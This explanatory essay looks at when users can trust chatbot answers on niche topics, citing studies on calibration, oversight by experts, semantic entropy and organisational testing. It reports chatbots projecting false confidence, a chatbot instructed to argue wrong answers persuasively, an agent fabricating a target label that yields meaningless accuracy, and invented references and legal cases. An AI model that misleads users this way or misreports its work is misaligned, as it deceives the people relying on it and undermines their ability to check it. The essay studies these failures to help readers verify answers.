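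Users who ask a chatbot about a niche subject often don't find out the correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for assigned answers as persuasively as possible, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. But they suggest that users won't learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot if they never find out which answers were wrong.

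### Confidence in the model and confidence in the reader

Models have some internal information about which answers are likely to be right, but readers don't usually see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much this impairs readers' judgment. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these ratings with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

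AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the standard explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. People's ratings became more accurate when the researchers selected the cases where this wording matched the model's own confidence. A chatbot could therefore help users by expressing its uncertainty, if its confidence is a useful guide in the subject.

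Most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they resemble users in an unfamiliar field. People seem to do better with everyday problems. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge chatbot advice on five common health problems, including heartburn and fever. Depending on the piece of advice, 62% to 87% agreed that accurate advice was accurate, while 11% to 36% agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. A confident tone made little difference. But the study had only five inaccurate answers, and the researchers classified them as inaccurate without having a clinician check.

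### Experts and novices

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. By default, the agent made up a "left the company" label from some of the data and then used the same data to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error, although the instructions had pointed out the missing information.

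In a study with 20 participants and a 30-minute limit, experts more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often left important decisions to the agent and struggled to judge the result. Participants who delegated more got more of the task done but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. A study this small and short can only suggest explanations.

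Experts can also be too sceptical. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of competitive quiz players, found that skilled players judged the AI's reliability better than less skilled ones, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22%. Yet players missed useful AI help in 3.9% of cases and followed misleading help in only 1.7%. Knowing the subject seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an error. Some programmers, for example, overlooked mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

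Knowledge of the wider field may help someone judge a chatbot's answer to a niche question. An engineer who has worked on other controllers might notice that a suggested S5 fault makes no sense, while an office IT technician sent to fix the same machine probably wouldn't.

### Signals a user can check

A web search gives a rough idea of how much independent material exists on a topic. In the invented example above, checking only the 10 niche answers out of the 100 would catch 4 of the 8.5 errors. But the search wouldn't help the engineer decide which niche answers to check, because it would flag them all.

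Searching for the particular fact is more useful than counting pages about the subject. For example, two independently written manuals that agree on what a machine's fault code means are better evidence than a thousand pages that mention the machine. However, a lot of text doesn't guarantee a good answer. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports on a test of five chatbots with 250 health questions. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. People write a lot about nutrition, but much of it is unreliable.

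Another check is to ask the same question several times, in new conversations and in different words. A more formal version, called semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If seven give one meaning, two another and one a third, it is about 0.80. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), earlier research found that this method had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That is far better than Steyvers and colleagues' readers did, though the questions were different.

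If a chatbot's answer changes when the question is repeated, that is a good reason to distrust it. A consistent answer is a weaker reason for trust, because a model may repeat the same common mistake every time. In the earlier test, models repeated most of their confident errors when researchers asked again. *HACK* (2025) also found that models made some errors with high certainty even though they had the correct knowledge.

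A chatbot's stated confidence is less useful. In the BMJ study, the chatbots sounded certain throughout and declined only two of the 250 questions, although about half of their answers were problematic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks, even after repeated failures, though some Claude models became much less overconfident. Asking a model to check its own answer may also help least on niche topics. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models detected more of their hallucinations on subjects where they had more knowledge.

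Even accurate confidence figures may not show which answers are wrong. A chatbot that says it is 75% sure of every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the figure can't help a user choose between answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives a less extreme example, in which lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the user would keep at most about 37 right ones and two wrong ones.

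Sources are the best signal if the user opens them and finds the claim there. A list of references proves little by itself. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), which covers the same health study, reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of ten references in 25 attempts. Some of the papers didn't exist. A real source can also be wrong or describe a different model of controller, so the engineer still needs to compare the part numbers.

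### What an organisation can do

An organisation in a niche field can test a chatbot on questions from its own work. The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, which advises doctors on medicines, did this with 70 consecutive queries. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT's without being told which was which. All three rated the centre's answers higher. The least experienced doctor gave them a median score of 5 out of 5, compared with 2 for ChatGPT.

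The same generation of ChatGPT had correctly answered 94.7% of the pharmacology questions in a German medical exam. Exam questions are evidently a poor substitute for questions about real patients, who may take several medicines at once. The test used GPT-3.5, so its scores are out of date, but the method would work as well with a current model.

A factory could do the same with questions from its maintenance records. Its engineers should write the correct answers and label each question as common or rare before seeing the chatbot's answers. They should report results for the two groups separately, and count wrong answers separately from refusals. The test should use the product, settings and documents that staff will use, because a chatbot's score when answering from memory is a poor guide to how well it answers with search.

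The rare group needs enough questions to give a useful result. If the true accuracy is 60%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 30 percentage points with 10 questions, 14 with 50 and 7 with 200. A random sample of 100 questions might include only ten rare ones, so it makes sense to collect extra rare questions. If the organisation also wants an overall score, it can weight the two groups' scores by how often staff ask each kind of question.

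Giving the chatbot manuals will often help more than switching to a larger model. The organisation can also choose tasks whose results are easy to check. For example, a chatbot could write a program to sort maintenance records, and an engineer could test the program on records whose correct order is known. If the chatbot gives the meaning of a fault code from memory, the engineer has to find the manual anyway to check the answer.

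Staff also need time and a reason to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking can use up the time a chatbot saves. It cites research that found service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that adding deliberate obstacles before people accept AI advice reduced overreliance, but users liked these systems less.

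An organisation may also lose the skills it needs to check a chatbot's answers. The same review describes a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so it doesn't establish that relying on AI caused the decline, and it involved an image-detection system rather than a chatbot. Still, a factory with one remaining S5 specialist has good reason to keep that person in practice.

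### Is the problem only recall?

Users can reasonably limit special caution to facts that a chatbot recalls without help. With the right tools, coding agents did well even in very rare programming languages, and search or supplied documents can fill gaps in what a model learned. A user who avoids chatbots for all S5 work would lose help with translating a manual or organising test results, where the controller's rarity may hardly matter.

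The case for broader caution is that niche subjects also make it harder to find the right documents, interpret them and notice mistakes. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. The models may still have known too little about the diseases. Rare diseases are also hard for doctors to diagnose, partly because common conditions can cause the same symptoms.

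The evidence that chatbots are less accurate on niche subjects is strongest for answers given without reference material, so caution matters most there. For other tasks, whether users can check an answer is a better guide to how far to trust it than how popular the subject is. A tested program in a rare language may deserve more trust than an untested diagnosis of a fault in a popular phone. If an engineer can't check a diagnosis and a mistake could injure someone, caution makes sense even when the chatbot has the right manual.

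### Who bears the cost

Some people ask niche questions because of where they live, what language they speak or what work they do. Badhe and colleagues describe a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States but much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia. Because both the country and the language differed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. An Amharic speaker asking about local customs faces both problems.

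Speakers of small languages may also pay more for worse answers. The software that divides text into tokens often splits words in these languages into many pieces, because developers designed it mainly around English. Many developers charge businesses by the token, so the same message can cost more in Amharic than in English.

Professionals outside large institutions can face a similar disadvantage. Krichevsky and colleagues note that smaller hospitals often can't afford a drug information centre, so their doctors may turn to a chatbot. Those doctors would have the fewest specialists to check its answers. Lawyers who work with local statutes or lower courts also rely on material that rarely appears in training text, and courts have punished some for submitting cases a chatbot invented. The developer may say the model worked as intended, leaving the user responsible for an error that was hard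 to detect.

Patients with rare diseases often have little information to turn to besides chatbots. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 patients and relatives, 62% were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of medical information from AI, but 78% hadn't discussed such information with a health professional.

The gap could also grow over time. If chatbots replace rare details with generic ones and people publish that text, later models may learn from it. Badhe and colleagues warn that this could gradually remove rare knowledge from the training text. Communities with few written records would be especially vulnerable, because they have less original text to offset the errors.
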